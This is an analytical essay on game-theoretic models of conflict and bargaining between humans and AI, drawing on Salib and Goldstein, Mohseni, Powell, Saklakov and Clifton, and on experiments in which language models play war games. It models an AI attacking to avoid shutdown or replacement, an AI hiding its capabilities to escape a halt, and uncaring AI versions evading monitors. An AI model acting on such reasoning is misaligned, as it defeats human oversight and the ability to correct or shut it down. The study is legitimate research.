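The AI is better at both designing and repairing, but it gives up 5 designs for each repair it does, while a person gives up only half a design. Both sides gain from any trade between those two rates. At 2 designs per repair, a person who does two repairs receives 4 designs, and could have made only 1 in the same time. The AI gives 4 designs for repairs that would have taken it as long as making 10, so it gains 6.

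That gain can be much smaller than the value of what the person uses up. The world's energy use averages 2.5 kilowatts per person. Suppose the AI's machine draws one kilowatt and the AI has other machines idle. With the person's energy it could run 2.5 machines and make 250 designs an hour, about forty times what it gains from the trade. The AI would still gain more from the energy if the person worked for nothing. Two repairs save the machine a tenth of an hour, so the person's labour is worth 100 watts of power. A human body burns that much all day, including when the person isn't working, and growing its food takes more energy.

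Comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade if each keeps what it has, but it gives the stronger party no reason to let the weaker one keep its energy and land. The argument for trade is better if the AI is short of something it can't get by taking people's resources. For example, if all its machines were already running, people's electricity would be of little use to it.

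### Attack or trade

Salib and Goldstein use a simple game to show why the two sides might fight even if both would be better off at peace. Both sides choose once, at the same time, whether to attack or to ignore the other and pursue their own goals. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
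| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Peace produces 6,000 in total and mutual attack only 2,000. But if humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, as it is for humans, so both attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The exact figures don't matter as long as their order stays the same. That order reflects four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources, attacks destroy some of what exists, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one does. The game also leaves out settlements of the kind in Fearon's model, so neither side can offer concessions to prevent an attack.

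Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Salib and Goldstein suppose that people respect this right but still make the AI work mostly for them, which gives the AI 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a mutual attack, and humans prefer its labour to the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. But this peace is fragile. If a successful lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of that to make it obey. That would leave them with less than 3,000, so they would do better to ignore the AI, which would then attack.

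Their own proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. In their model, a buyer and a seller each gain 3 if both keep their side of a bargain. Without courts, a party who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets 0. If a court makes the cheater pay damages, each gets 2, so both do best by keeping the bargain. No court could enforce a contract against war, since the winner could destroy the court and whoever might sue. Ordinary contracts can still discourage war because they give each side a future income that an attack would end. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack.

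Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the exchanges are frequent enough. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the 5,000 gained from a successful attack is worth the same as 250 a year forever, so with each exchange worth 3, the two sides would need at least 84 exchanges a year. If they made only 50, trade would never be worth as much as the attack, however long it lasted. Frequent exchanges seem likely in a large economy, but an attack might also be worth much more than 1,667 times the value of one exchange.

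Mutual attack is still possible with repeated trade, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side will prefer it only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to stay peaceful. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17 percent chance is enough. Larger gains from trade make peace easier to reach, but each side still needs some confidence that the other will stay peaceful.

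The trade must also have no known end, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. If both sides knew which exchange would be the last, they would attack then, because they would have no later income to protect. Each side could foresee this and would try to attack one exchange earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier exchange, back to the first. If both sides could predict when machines would be able to do all human work, that date might have the same effect.

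There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies had similar abilities, and none could replace the others with machines.

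Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of roughly human ability, within a wide range, and exclude those that could reliably overpower humanity. Such AIs "may simply not need anything from humans" and may run no risk by attacking. Salib and Goldstein add that an AI could be far more intelligent than people and still not belong to the excluded group, because comparative advantage might make human work valuable to it.

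### Restraint without kindness

The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers AIs that are too strong for people to punish, but starts with one that people can punish. This AI gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which people own, so it can either buy the zinc or steal it. It buys if it expects a severe enough punishment for theft, and people will punish theft only if they lose less by punishing it than by ignoring it. If punishing a theft would lose them 30 units, they will respond to a theft of 100 but not to a theft of 20. An AI could therefore steal 20 units again and again, unless people punished small thefts to discourage later ones.

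In the next case the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. They stay if the AI takes a moderate amount, but leave if it takes everything, which lowers its later income. Thompson then removes the rivals from the case, so people have nowhere to go. Taking everything still lowers the AI's later income, because people have less reason to produce. A patient AI would therefore tax them and leave them enough to keep working.

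The same condition decides both cases. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets every year by taking a moderate amount. If a unit next year is worth δ units now, the AI takes the moderate amount when

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δ × s / (1 − δ)

which is the same as

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose that taking everything brings in 100 units in the first year and 10 in each later year, while a tax brings in 40 every year. The AI prefers the tax if its discount factor, δ, is above two thirds. At a discount rate of 5 percent, δ is about 0.95, so the tax is worth 840 units and taking everything is worth only 300. Thompson expects AIs to be patient, since a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan.

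Caring about future income gives an AI a reason to keep trading with people only if they produce more for it than it could make with their resources. If it seized the mines, power stations and land, it could run them itself, and its income would then depend on how well it ran them.

| AI's yearly income after taking everything | Value of taking everything | Value of taxing people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 840 |
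| 37 | 840 | 840 |
| 60 | 1,300 | 840 |

At 60 units a year, the AI would take everything, and a more patient AI would have more reason to, because it would care more about the later years. Thompson anticipates this objection and argues that an AI would have better uses for its computing power than making zinc, so it would leave that work to people. This is the argument from comparative advantage again, and it has the same weakness, because an AI that could build cheap machines to mine zinc would not have to divert computing power from anything important.

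The last case is an AI that has only one chance to take what people have, and so has no interest in their future. People respond by producing only enough for themselves, which leaves little to steal, so the AI has to pay them in advance if it wants more. Suppose the zinc would be worth 50 units to the AI on delivery, and it could make 40 units now by putting its effort elsewhere. It will pay in advance if it values a unit on delivery at least as much as 0.8 units now. People wouldn't have to organise a strike, since anyone who produced a surplus before being paid would lose it.

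An AI could gain from paying people to produce goods that don't exist yet. But land, mines and power stations already exist, and an AI could seize them without paying anyone. It might also force people to work. Thompson treats slavery as a kind of taxation and argues that a patient owner would provide food and health care if this raised output. The owner would not provide them to people whose work was worth less than their food.

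Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only when people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. The table suggests an exception, because a patient AI would also take everything if it could use people's resources better than they do. He also considers a self-sufficient AI that has little reason to steal but whose industry pollutes the planet, and suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. But such an AI would have little use for payment unless people had something it wanted and couldn't take.

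### Dependence, damage and need

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, puts people's usefulness and their resources into one model. He asks whether a peaceful bargain would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. There is one unit of resources. Humans receive a share x and the AI receives 1 − x. If humans receive enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure, the AI produces

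κ × (1 − x)

where κ is its capability, meaning how much it produces for its own goal from each unit of resources. Without human help it produces only a fraction θ of that amount. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence, so an AI with θ = 0 depends on people completely and one with θ = 1 doesn't need them at all.

If bargaining fails, the AI has all the resources but no human help, and humans can do it some damage. He writes this damage as a fraction γ of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help. The AI is then left with κ × (θ − γ), so if it has no concern for people, it accepts a bargain when

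κ × (1 − x) > κ × (θ − γ)

Capability cancels out, and the condition becomes

x < (1 − θ) + γ

The right-hand side is the AI's dependence on people plus the damage they could do. Let x_h be the share that people need to be as well off as before AI. A bargain can give them more than this only if

x_h < (1 − θ) + γ

The share must also be large enough to keep people working, and Mohseni sets this minimum at 5 percent in his illustrations. This limit has the same form as the one from Fearon's model, in which people could keep a share equal to their chance of winning plus the AI's cost of war.

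How much people need depends on what they can do with their share. Mohseni measures their welfare as

1 − e^(−s × x)

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and s = 1, so their welfare is 0.632. If AI raises s to 3, they reach the same level with a third of the resources. At s = 10 they need only a tenth.

| | AI that needs people | AI that hardly needs people |
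|---|---|---|
| Dependence, 1 − θ | 50% | 10% |
| Damage people could do, γ | 10% | 5% |
| Limit on what the AI would concede | 60% | 15% |
| Share people need when s = 3 | 33% | 33% |
| Can a bargain leave people as well off as before? | Yes | No |

The AI in the first column could leave people 40 percent of the resources and keep 60 percent of its full output. If bargaining failed, it would keep only 40 percent. The AI in the second column would keep 67 percent of its full output if it gave people the third of the resources they need, but 85 percent if bargaining failed, so it would refuse. If it left people 15 percent of the resources, the most it would accept, their welfare would be 0.36, a little over half of what it was before AI.

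Failing the test doesn't mean there will be a war. The second AI would still rather concede 14 percent than fight, and people might accept that if they expected even less from fighting. But people would be worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

Economic growth could change the result in the second column. If AI made people's resources ten times as productive, people would need only 10 percent, and the AI would concede up to 15 percent. But the damage people could do might shrink as a fraction of the AI's output. If they could destroy 5 units, that would be 5 percent of what an AI producing 100 could make, but only 0.5 percent for one producing 1,000. Capability matters in the model in this way, although it cancels out of the condition. For an AI that no longer needs people, the condition is x_h < γ. Mohseni doesn't call a bargain that rests only on threats of damage mutually beneficial,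 because the AI would do better without humans.

He assumes that independence rises and the relative damage falls as AIs become more capable, but doesn't derive either trend. He also divides a fixed stock of resources, so the AI loses every unit that people keep. A space-faring AI could find resources elsewhere, and the main effect of sparing people might be a short delay.

### Who gets the gains

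Meeting the condition makes a good bargain possible, but people might not get it. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only enough to make them accept the deal and keep working. Suppose that people would keep half of their pre-AI welfare if bargaining failed, and that 5 percent of resources is enough to keep them working. With s = 3, that 5 percent would give them only 22 percent of their pre-AI welfare, so the AI would have to offer them enough to bring them up to half. It would offer no more than that even if it depended on them completely.

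Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of parameter values in the model, leaving out any damage people could do to the AI. A bargain that benefited both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but the two sides reached such a bargain in only 37 percent. The difference comes from the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, and he warns that they are not probabilities.

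If several AIs competed for people's help, the human share could rise. But no AI would bid more than that help was worth to it, so the share could not rise above 1 − θ. Similarly, Thompson's rival AIs would stop competing for people once they had no use for human output.

Competition among people reduces what they gain from trade with an AI. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups, they underbid one another until each gets only what it would have had if bargaining failed. People therefore benefit from an AI's dependence only if whoever supplies it has no competitors. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls the computing that the AI needs. This group stays better off than before AI, without any goodwill from the AI, until the AI is 92 percent independent. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI must already care about them a great deal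 when it is 50 percent independent. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Still, the model suggests that control over chip factories would protect the owners first, and other people only if the owners shared what they gained.

### Halting an AI that is growing stronger

People can see their bargaining position getting worse while they can still stop it. Another part of Mohseni's model lets people halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI after a first period. If they halt, both sides keep what they have under the first bargain; otherwise, the two sides bargain again when the AI is stronger. People halt when they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off, even if some other division would have left both sides better off.

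In Mohseni's example, the AI becomes 50 times as capable between the two periods, and s rises from 3 to 10. He then varies how independent the later AI is and how much bargaining power it has. If the AI gives no weight to human welfare, people halt at a loss to both sides in 65 percent of the cases. If it gives 80 percent weight to their welfare and 20 percent to its own goal, they halt at such a loss in 86 percent. The more caring AI leaves people everything in the first period, so they have more to protect. In the second period they would need only 30 percent of the resources to be as well off as in the first, but they can't rely on getting that share. The AI could use the other 70 percent far more productively than before. The wasteful halts disappear only when the weight on human welfare passes about 99.5 percent.

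They would also disappear if the AI could bind itself in advance to a later division. This is an example of the commitment problem, and Mohseni thinks any solution would have to come early. The promise has to bind an AI that may later outwit whoever enforces it, and people will get better terms if they negotiate while the AI still needs them.

The threat of a halt gives a capable AI a reason to appear weak. Suppose continuing is worth 100 units to it and tests catch 60 percent of AIs that hide their abilities. Hiding then brings an expected 40 units, so the AI will hide if the effort of hiding uses up fewer than 40. In the model, this is true of every highly capable AI, including those that care about people, provided that highly capable AIs are rare enough for people to trust an AI that seems weak. Catching an AI hiding its abilities would therefore not show that its goals were bad. Mohseni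 recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, since that rewards concealment.

### When only concern for people is left

If an AI needs nothing from people and they can't hurt it, only its concern for them can keep them as well off as before. Let α be the weight that it gives to their welfare, with 1 − α on its own goal. Mohseni shows that α must be greater than

κ × x_h / (κ × x_h + 0.632)

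With x_h at one third, the required weight is 0.84 when κ is 10 and 0.998 when κ is 1,000. These numbers depend on the units he uses to measure the two sides' welfare, but in any units the required weight approaches 1 if the AI's use for resources grows without limit compared with people's. A more capable AI gives up more of its own goal for each unit of resources it leaves to people, so it has to care about them more. The formula doesn't cover the slight concern Greenblatt describes, because an AI with that concern would set aside a small share for people without weighing every unit against its own goal.

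An AI's concern for people would also have to survive competition between versions of the AI. Suppose that caring versions leave people 10 percent of their resources and uncaring versions leave nothing. If each version grows in proportion to what it keeps, the uncaring ones spread unless they are penalised by more than 10 percent on average, for example by developers retiring them or customers leaving. A 30 percent chance of losing half their resources would be enough, since the average loss is 15 percent. If they learned to avoid detection and the chance fell to 15 percent, the average loss would be 7.5 percent and they would spread. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, each uncaring version also means one fewer honest monitor, so the chance of a penalty falls as uncaring versions spread. A 30 percent chance at the start would then protect people only while uncaring versions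 make up less than a third of the population.

### Mohseni's replies to objections

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, descend from bacteria that were once independent, and people have kept farm animals for thousands of years. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last while the stronger partner needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the mitochondrion's necessary work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and cars replaced them. Horses are the closer comparison to humans, because they lost their value as workers while people still wanted the land that fed them.

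Defenders of comparative advantage may reply that people will always add something to what an AI can produce. Mohseni agrees that this would keep θ below 1, but points out that people's contribution must be worth more than the share they need. He notes that even the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks human work could stay well paid, accepts that it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI if energy can be turned into computing.

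An AI that didn't need people might leave them alone, and Barnett argues that it would have less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking what they have. But an AI could impoverish people without fighting, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni also agrees with Barnett that people who want only goods and services would take few resources to satisfy. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and it would accept that only if it cared about them to some extent.

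Courts and governments could protect people whatever the AI wanted, but only if someone enforced their rules. Mohseni treats a penalty from such an institution as part of the damage γ, so the penalty has to stay large compared with what the AI could produce. Salib and Goldstein's contracts face a similar limit, because the AI has less to lose from breaking them as trade with people becomes less valuable to it. A law could still bind the AI after people had lost all power over it, but if the enforcer were another AI, people would depend on whether that AI cared about them.

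## Why the two sides might fight even at a loss

Two sides can go to war even when a settlement would leave both better off, because they disagree about who would win or don't trust each other to keep a deal. The numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named study or model.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the stake. The AI thinks its probability of winning is 0.9, while humans think it is only 0.5. The AI won't accept less than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the stake, and humans won't accept less than 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. These add up to 1.12, so no division satisfies both.

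If a war would destroy a share d of the stake, a settlement is possible only when

p_AI − p_H ≤ d / (1 − d)

where p_AI is the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning and p_H is the humans' estimate of that same chance. A war that destroyed a fifth of the stake would leave room for a disagreement of 25 percentage points. A covert seizure that destroyed only 2 percent would leave room for about 2 points. The less a war would destroy, the more closely the two sides have to agree about who would win it.

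Goldstein thinks such disagreement is more likely with an AI than between two states, because an AI's strength is hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between humans and an AI to learn from. An AI also develops its methods in training, so its makers can't learn them by studying a design, and it may behave differently in conditions they haven't tested.

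Goldstein argues that the two sides might arrive at different estimates even if they were equally uncertain, because they may analyse evidence in different ways and because many people doubt an AI could ever be a serious opponent. This overconfidence is the stronger reason, since today's language models learn largely from human writing and may reason much as people do. In the example, people who were certain of victory would offer the AI at most a fifth of the stake, and any AI that thought it had more than a one in four chance of winning would refuse.

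### Reasons to hide or exaggerate strength

The two sides could settle a disagreement by showing each other what they know, but either might lose by doing so. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* explains how secrecy can lead a rational side to gamble that its opponent will give way. The essay is part of a series on conflict between AGIs (AIs with broadly human abilities or better) that Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) introduce in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*

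Suppose the AI is either strong, with a 90 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 percent chance, and only the AI knows which. A war would again destroy a fifth of the stake. Humans make one final offer. If they offer 0.72 of the stake, either kind of AI will accept, and they keep 0.28. If they offer 0.24, a weak AI will accept and leave them 0.76, but a strong one will fight, leaving them an expected 0.08. If they think both kinds are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.42 to them on average, so they make it despite the even chance of war. They would offer 0.72 only if they thought the AI was more than 71 percent likely to be strong.

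A strong AI could get the better offer by proving its strength. Claiming to be strong wouldn't work, because a weak AI would make the same claim. A demonstration would be more convincing, but if the AI showed it could break into a power company's computers, it would help the company repair the flaw. The AI also has a reason to seem weak, since people may halt a capable AI out of fear, as in Mohseni's model. So people would have reason to doubt the AI whether it claimed to be strong or weak.

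Clifton notes that the ability to prove one's strength can sometimes lead all sides to reveal it. The strongest do so to get better terms. Others then take silence as a sign of weakness, so the next strongest reveal their strength too, and so on. This can fail if the proof would also expose a vulnerability. He suggests that AIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them report back only what the bargain requires. Humans can't copy themselves, so they would have to rely on inspectors whom the AI might deceive or distrust.

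### Power that shifts before a promise comes due

Two sides that agree about their odds of winning may still fight if those odds are about to change. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers a side that is weak today and will be strong later. To prevent an attack now, it has to promise its opponent a large share of future resources. But once it is strong, it can do better by breaking the promise, so the opponent has reason not to believe it. This is called the commitment problem.

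Suppose the future is worth 100 units, of which 10 arrive this year and 90 later. War would reduce each side's payoff by 10 units. Humans would win with probability 0.7 this year, but only 0.2 next year.

| | Calculation | Value to humans |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.7 × 100 − 10 | 60 |
| All of this year's income | | 10 |
| Best bargain next year | 90 − (0.8 × 90 − 10) | 28 |
| Most they can get by waiting | 10 + 28 | 38 |

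Humans can get at most 28 from a bargain, because the AI could expect 62 from a war next year and wouldn't accept less. Humans therefore attack now. They expect 60 from the war and the AI expects 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, so the two sides together end up with 80 units and lose 20.

Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave humans 70 units and the AI 30. But this year's income is only 10, so at least 60 of the humans' units would have to arrive after this year, when the AI could refuse to hand over more than 28.

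More generally, humans attack if

p₁ × V − c > f + p₂ × (V − f) + c

where V is the value of the future, f the part of it that arrives this year, c each side's cost of war, and p₁ and p₂ the humans' chances of winning now and next year. In the example, they could be willing to wait if their chance next year were at least 44 percent, or if war cost each side at least 21 units. Powell (2004) finds the same mechanism in models of coups and of civil wars over secession.

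Goldstein expects the balance of power between humans and AIs to shift quickly. Adding data and compute has made AI systems more capable in a fairly predictable way, but some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AIs may start to speed up their own improvement. Sudden jumps worry him most, because Fearon's later work suggests that rational sides can often avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually. Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

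Some agreements would themselves shift power. If an AI accepted an off-switch, it would be less likely to win a later war, so people could demand more from it. If people let it improve itself, it could later demand more from them. Powell argues that disputes over things that can't be divided are commitment problems too. A lottery for control of the off-switch, for example, works only if the loser honours the result instead of fighting.

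### An AI facing replacement

A side that expects to grow stronger would normally do best to wait. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that the standard models predict this, yet Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while they were weak but growing stronger.

AI technology can keep getting stronger while any particular AI system has little time left to act. Companies regularly replace their systems, and a misaligned system may expect its successor to have different goals. Suppose the stakes and costs are the same as before and the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning this year, so war is worth 20 units to it. Next year its owner will replace it, and by then it will be unable to resist. Waiting would therefore get it at most 10 units, which is all of this year's income. It attacks even though it will probably lose, and it would do so with any chance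 of winning above 20 percent.

Here the humans can't make a believable promise. The AI would prefer to wait if it trusted them to give it more than 10 units after its retirement, perhaps by using those units to advance its goals. But once the AI is powerless, its owner has no need to keep the promise. An owner who foresees an attack may also replace the AI earlier or without warning, which gives the AI a reason to attack even earlier. The problem would largely disappear if the successor shared the AI's goals, but humans may be replacing the AI because they dislike those goals.

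### A model of shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI that might be shut down at any time would do better to seize control. The AI earns 1 unit in each step of time. It values a unit in the next step at γ units now, and humans shut it down with probability p in each step. If it never attacks, it can expect

1 / (1 − γ × (1 − p))

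If it takes over, it pays a cost C, earns nothing in that step, and is safe for ever after. This is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99, an AI that nobody would ever shut down could expect 100 units. A 1 percent chance of shutdown in each step reduces this to 50.25. A takeover is worth 99 − C, where C is what the AI loses in the takeover, so the AI attacks if C is less than 48.75 units. The second row of the table applies the same formulas to a lower risk of shutdown, and the other rows are Saklakov's own cases.

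| Discount factor, γ | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of staying peaceful | Value of takeover before its cost | AI attacks if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 91 | 99 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | never attacks |

The result depends on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, the patient AI in the first row would need a better than 51 percent chance of success even if fighting cost nothing. If fighting cost 20 units, it would need 71 percent. The model also treats the cost as a one-time loss that doesn't grow with the AI's future income. A war that permanently halved that income would deter the AI.

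The length of a step also matters. If a step is a day, a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step means a 97 percent chance of shutdown within a year. If a step is a year, the same risk would lower the value of staying peaceful for the AI by only a sixth, at the 5 percent discount rate used in earlier sections.

Saklakov also treats the choice as a game. He concludes that peace can't last if the AI would gain or break even by attacking, because humans will foresee the attack and shut the AI down first. But he compares war only with the present arrangement, not with a settlement. The AI in his model gains nothing from people's resources, and it would never attack if the risk of shutdown were zero. Humans could therefore weaken its motive by making shutdown less likely. Cutting the risk to 0.1 percent would deter the patient AI from any takeover that cost it more than 8 units, if it believed them.

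In his model, peace is stable only if the AI would lose by attacking and humans know this. He warns that humans may be unable to check, because working out the best plan for an agent with limited information can, in the worst case, take an impractical amount of computing. A particular AI may be easier to check, though, if its structure simplifies the problem.

### The advantage of striking first

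A surprise attack can immediately change each side's odds of winning. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that Powell treats this as another large, rapid shift in power, because a side that doesn't attack lets its opponent gain the advantage.

Suppose that two evenly matched sides dispute 100 units, that war costs each of them 10, and that whoever attacks first has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each side can expect 60 units from striking first, and no division of the 100 units gives both sides 60. They can settle only if the first attacker's chance of winning is no more than 60 percent.

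In a war with an AI, humans might win by cutting its power before it had copied itself elsewhere, and the AI might win by copying itself first. Goldstein adds that AIs could make decisions very quickly, which would force people to hurry and make mistakes. Either side could reduce the danger by making sure it could survive an attack. People could keep power stations and hospitals that work without computer networks. An AI could hide copies of itself, but people might see that as preparation for war, since they could no longer switch it off.

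Raising the cost of war can encourage aggression. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) models a dispute in which either side can demand more of a resource, and the other then gives in or fights. As a simplified example, suppose the side responding to a demand would have a 40 percent chance of winning 100 units in a war. If fighting costs it 10 units, it will accept any demand that leaves it at least 30. If fighting costs it 30, it will accept as little as 10. The higher cost lets the other side demand 90 units instead of 70, so making a demand becomes more tempting, and war breaks out if both sides make demands at once. Once war is costly enough, further increases make demands rarer, because a clash would be too damaging. Threatening to wreck data centres might therefore encourage bolder demands unless the damage would be very large.

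### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein thinks that a war between humans and an AI would also be hard to contain. He describes a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the fighting, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

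Human enemies have often kept their wars within conspicuous limits, such as not crossing a coast or border, or not using poison gas. These limits hold partly because both sides have similar things to lose. They might not hold in a war with an AI, which might have no cities or civilians, wouldn't be hurt by biological weapons, and might have data centres inside human cities. Unlimited fighting would make a war worse, but not necessarily more likely, because if both sides expected it, they would have more to gain from a settlement.

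Goldstein considers only AIs of roughly human-level power, and he thinks war with them is more likely if their power grows quickly or in sudden jumps. He doesn't give a probability of war.

To address these causes, he recommends better tests of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and a ban on AIs improving other AIs. He suggests that people could help keep a war limited by giving AIs bodies and a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of data centres. He also suggests more trade with AIs and a place for them in democratic politics.

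A limit on growth addresses the commitment problem most directly, but an AI strong enough to resist might fight the limit. It would be easier to impose before AIs became that strong, though rival companies and governments would all have to follow it. A territory would give an AI something to lose, but also a place to build up its strength.

### Why very capable agents might still fight

More capable AIs might be better than people at proving what they intend and binding themselves to agreements. Clifton gives three reasons why they could still fight at a loss. Early AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can make themselves transparent. An AI that took the time to become transparent might fall behind its rivals. And some facts, such as how willing a whole civilisation of AIs is to fight, may be too complicated to prove.

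Two sides can also commit to demands that conflict. Suppose each must commit to demanding either 40 or 60 of 100 units before it learns the other's choice. If both demand 40, they split the total evenly. If both demand 60, they fight a war that leaves each with 30. A side should expect to do better by demanding 60 if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to demand 40. If both sides think this, both demand 60 and they fight, even though both commitments are fully believable.

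DiGiovanni points out that AIs could make conditional commitments, such as demanding everything from an opponent that is certain to give in but accepting half from anyone else. Two AIs with such commitments can still make incompatible demands. A commenter on his essay suggested punishing excessive demands in proportion to the excess. By the commenter's calculation, two sides that each insisted on 51 percent would then get about 47 percent each, which is much better than a war. Clifton describes a similar safeguard, in which the two sides agree beforehand to bargain again if their first commitments clash.

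An AI might also not regard a conflict as a loss. Clifton considers an AI that wants to harm its opponent, and another that would rather punish an opponent forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. He thinks the extreme cases are unlikely, but milder versions also leave less room for agreement. In the earlier example, the AI expects 0.72 from war and humans expect 0.08, so the two sides can normally settle on any share for the AI between 0.72 and 0.92. If the AI valued each unit that humans lost as much as a unit it gained, it would refuse anything below 0.82, which halves the range. If it cared only about harming humans, the range would disappear.

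He suggests that training could produce such motives by rewarding AIs for beating one another. An AI scored on its rank gains as much by lowering a rival's result as by improving its own.

People could suffer badly even from a conflict that barely harmed the AIs involved. If two AIs fought over a power grid, and each lost 1 unit while people lost 50, settling would save the AIs only 2 units in total. Better bargaining between them would prevent the war only if it used up less than those 2 units, unless the AIs also counted people's losses.

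### Experiments with language models

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides some evidence of how present-day language models behave in such situations. Models played a repeated game in which each player chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The outcomes ranked as in Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, from attacking alone (best) to being attacked while doing nothing (worst).

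The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and Google's Gemini. Each played 20 games of each of four versions, 320 games in total. The basic version had two players, who didn't know how long the game would last. The other versions added a third player, a known end after ten rounds, or non-binding public messages. The table shows the share of games that ended in war.

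| Model | Basic game | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81% | 100% | 42.5% |

When players knew which round would be the last, all 80 games led to war, and in 60 of them the war began in the first round. Some models reasoned backwards from the last round to the first, as two trading partners might if they knew when their trade would end. Letting players exchange messages reduced the number of wars, even though they were free to break their word. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, so that neither would need to fear a surprise.

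The differences between models are as striking as the effect of the rules. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic game, while GPT-5's games nearly always ended in war, so a general war rate for "AI" means little. We can also learn little about bargaining from the experiment, because the players couldn't divide anything or offer concessions. The instructions ranked the outcomes but attached no real consequences to them, and the models played against copies of themselves, not people. Chupilkin presents the results as a way to explore theories of conflict, not as a forecast.

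*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini through simulated nuclear crises, in which they signalled their intentions and then acted. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitments in 85 percent of its games, Gemini in 71 percent and GPT-5.2 in 62 percent. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had signalled 84 percent of the time, bluffed 13 percent of the time and went further than it had signalled 3 percent of the time. A record of keeping its word when little is at stake could help an AI reach a settlement, but could also make a later deception more effective.

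### Proposed repairs and their limits

Verification would help most with disagreements about strength. Inspectors could count chips and test what an AI can do, which would narrow the gap between the two sides' estimates. Verification would help much less with shifting power, because that problem can arise even when both sides know the odds exactly, as they did in the example where humans preferred 60 units to 38.

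That case calls for a promise that still binds the AI when it is stronger. Clifton suggests that two AIs could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI might change its own goals to make its promises more believable. Others would need to observe those goals, at least in part. Humans can't rewrite their goals this way, and a new government can repeal the last one's laws, so an AI facing replacement would still have little reason to trust human promises.

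The same techniques would also make threats more believable, as Miller and colleagues recognise. Clifton warns that a partial improvement in the ability to make commitments could lead to more conflict by emboldening AIs to threaten one another more often.

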